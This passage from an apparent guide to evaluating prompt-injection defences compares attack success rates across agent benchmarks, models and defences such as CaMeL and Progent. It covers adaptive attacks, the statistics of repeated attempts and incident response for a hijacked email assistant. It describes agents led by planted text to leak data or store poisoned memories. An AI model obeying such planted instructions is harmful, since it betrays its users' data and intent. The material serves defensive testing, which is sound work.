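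These results understate the performance of defences that rely on a person's approval, because Li and colleagues instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. They also used a fixed attack and describe the benchmark's attacks as relatively weak against the latest models, so AgentDyn is a better test of utility than of security.

*AutoDojo* instead adapts the attack over six rounds. In each round, a language model reviews how often earlier versions of the planted text worked and writes a new one. Its only feedback is whether attacks succeeded, and it isn't told which defence is running. On AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o mini, this raised attack success against PIGuard from 0.0 to 28.0 percent and against DataFilter from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. Of the five defences that had kept the standard attack's success rate low on this model, only Progent showed no increase. CaMeL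 was the most effective defence overall but usually lost the most utility.

The adaptive attacks worked much better when the user's request was vague. Against PIGuard, they succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the user specified the action and its details, but 54.2 percent when the user let the content determine the action, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Against Progent and DRIFT, the success rate stayed at or below 11 percent for every kind of request, partly because these defences often allow only read-only tools when a request is vague. Tests of the email assistant should therefore include requests as vague as those its users make.

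### What a sound test reports

A success rate means little unless the report also gives:

- **What the attacker knew.** An attacker who can study the defence and see a detector's scores, as in some of the tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*, is much stronger than one who sees only whether an attack worked.
- **How many attempts the attacker had**, and whether each could build on the last. The adaptive test of Progent, for example, used one handwritten attack and no search.
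- **Utility with and without attacks**, including tasks that require the agent to follow a harmless instruction from someone else.
- **False alarms**, measured on ordinary material from the setting where the defence will run.
- **The raw counts**, because "0 percent" can mean none of 20 or none of 2,000.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, ran its own experiments on hijacking agents. NIST concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive and that shared test frameworks need continuous improvement. This is advice to testers, and products don't have to pass it as a standard.

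### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63.0 percent with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues say these figures come from coding environments, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark, apparently the Agent Red Teaming test for tool use. Anthropic reports the coding test separately, with success rates of 0.3 percent after one attempt and 10.0 percent after 200 when the model used extended thinking.

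If each attempt had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.047, this gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The last column of the table shows the success rates we would expect if 37 percent of scenarios resisted every available attack and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5 percent chance of working.

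| Attempts | Measured | If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work | If 37% of scenarios resisted everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The fit is close, but three numbers aren't enough to show that the remaining scenarios are immune. Attacks on them might have succeeded after a thousand attempts, or a different kind of attack might have worked. Gray Swan chose the attacks because they had worked on several models, so the attacks may have been similar to one another, in which case a scenario that resisted one would tend to resist the rest.

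A list of the scenarios in which an agent failed is therefore more useful to its owner than the average rate. For example, an email assistant might be safe when summarising newsletters but fail quickly when handling invoices.

### Figures from 2026

Attack success rates fell considerably in 2026, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the tests also changed. TechFeed reports that a new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks replaced Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had nearly saturated the old one. So the 63.0 percent success rate against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts can't be compared directly with the 2.0 percent against Opus 5 after 15.

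The system card for Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July, gives these results on the new benchmark:

| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1 percent of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Models differ enough that choosing one is a security decision. Luna, the least resistant model in the table, was the main model in MemoryDojo's tests of poisoned memory, so those results may overstate the danger to agents running on more resistant models.

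The benchmark reuses attacks that people developed against other models, and someone working directly on Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic therefore also ran adaptive tests. These are the results with extended thinking:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
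| Browsing | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, only 0.56 percent of attempts against the model alone succeeded, but almost a third of the scenarios had at least one successful attempt. A company that published only the first figure would make its agent look much safer. Even the coding test wasn't fully adapted to Opus 5, because the attacker had trained on earlier models.

Opus 5 failed in none of the browsing scenarios when it ran with two safeguards, one that screens tool results and one that blocks dangerous tool calls. This result led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. However, the model alone failed in 11 scenarios, so the result is better evidence for layered defences than for relying on a well-trained model.

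Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one respect. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weakness as text that users paste in themselves. An improvement on web pages and tool results therefore needn't extend to every input in an agent's inventory. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work.

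*AutoPI* notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the new benchmark in their reports, and that an open-source version is available. This should make it easier to compare companies.

### A public contest and a 14-model study

The benchmark's attacks came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 models, and in many scenarios they also had to hide the attack from the user. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* reports that contestants made more than 272,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts on the most resistant model to 8.5 percent on the least resistant.

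A contest like this produces a greater variety of attacks than one research team could write. Its success rates are harder to interpret, because they include beginners' failed experiments as well as experts' polished attacks, and contestants may put more effort into some models than others. An attacker can also reuse a text that works, so the 0.5 percent rate doesn't mean that each hostile email has a 1-in-200 chance of succeeding.

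Another way to compare models is to change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), published in October, presents an adaptive method of this kind from a study of 14 models. This approach is useful because an agent's security depends on much more than its model, as the gap between OpenClaw and HERMES in the MPBench tests showed. A study that compared two complete products could easily wrongly attribute such a gap to the model. However, a controlled test may miss failures that arise only when several features interact, as they did in EchoLeak.

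### What zero successes can show

If n independent attempts all fail, the highest true success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

For example, at a true rate of 14 percent, 20 attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
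| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the *Trojan Hippo* tests, one of 20 attacks succeeded when the assistant stored only the user's words, and none of 20 succeeded when mail was blocked after the assistant recalled untrusted content. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be up to about 22 percent for the first defence and 14 percent for the second, so the test alone can't show which is safer. Even a 1 percent rate may be too high for an assistant that anyone can email. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent a hundred messages would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

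The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks to come, and prompt injection tests often violate both assumptions. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse the same 27 attacker goals, usually with the same attack wording. If none succeeds, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5 percent on the attack success rate, but this is very weak evidence of how often a differently worded attack would succeed. Real attackers also look for cases the test left out instead of choosing attacks at random.

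A proof can cover every possible wording of an attack, which no number of trials can. The block on sending mail in *Trojan Hippo* has such a proof, so its zero success rate for attacks is much stronger evidence than 20 failed attacks alone. *AutoDojo* describes CaMeL as structurally immune to rewording if its policies are correct. But a proof applies only while its assumptions hold, and the hostile tools in the APEX comparison may have violated CaMeL's.

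The most useful tests of a defence with a proof are attempts to break the proof's assumptions. For the email assistant, testers could check whether pasted text counts as the user's own, whether any tool can send data without going through the monitor, and what label a new data source gets if nobody assigns one.

### Responding to a suspected breach

Suppose the email assistant's user finds an invoice in the sent folder that went to an address nobody recognises. The cause could be a planted instruction in a recent email, a false preference stored months ago or a stolen password. The response should first limit the damage while preserving the evidence needed to find the cause.

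1. **Cut outbound access.** Stop the assistant from sending mail, making web requests and running in the background. An administrator may have to do this in the provider's settings, because blocks on the company's own network wouldn't stop a leak like ShadowLeak. Leave the mailbox and memory as they are for now.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the assistant's access to the mailbox, then replace every other secret it could read, including passwords in old emails. Taking the assistant offline isn't enough, because a thief can use a stolen password without it.
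3. **Keep the logs.** Copy the logs, the stored memory and any suspicious messages before anyone deletes or restarts anything. The most useful records show the user's exact words, each tool call with its arguments, approvals, network connections and changes to memory. Syed and colleagues list gaps in audit trails among the failures that prevent a later investigation, so someone has to turn logging on in advance. The copies need protection too.
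4. **Trace the affected sessions.** Work backwards from the invoice to the email or memory that supplied the address. Then work forwards to every session that read that email or recalled that memory, and check what the assistant did there. Other employees may have received the same message.
5. **Remove or roll back stored entries.** Delete the false preference along with any summaries, procedures, records of the assistant's own actions and other notes that came from it. If the trail is unclear, restore a copy of the memory from before the first suspicious message, then add back later preferences as the user confirms them. Quarantine the email as well, or the assistant may read it and save the same preference again.
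6. **Retest.** Replay the attack on an isolated copy of the assistant with invented data, many times and with reworded versions, and confirm that ordinary tasks still work. One failed replay proves little, because an attack that works 30 percent of the time fails on most attempts. Access to reading mail can then return first, and sending can return later with approval for each message.

Restoring an old copy of the memory also erases legitimate preferences saved since that copy was made, while deleting entries one by one risks missing a malicious one. Source labels make targeted deletion much safer because the software can find every entry that came from a particular email. Without labels, restoring the old copy is usually better.

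These steps are good practice, and the main public guidance is advisory. Private companies can generally choose whether to follow recommendations from NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), unless a contract or regulator makes them binding. David C's NCSC advice to limit what a confused model can do is one example. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes memory poisoning in its list for agentic applications, but the list has no legal force. Syed and colleagues propose a development process with monitoring and escalation procedures, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated it empirically.

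Reporting a breach can be a legal duty. Under UK data protection law, for example, an organisation must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It may have to report before it has finished tracing the affected sessions, and its first estimate of whose data leaked will depend on the logs it kept.
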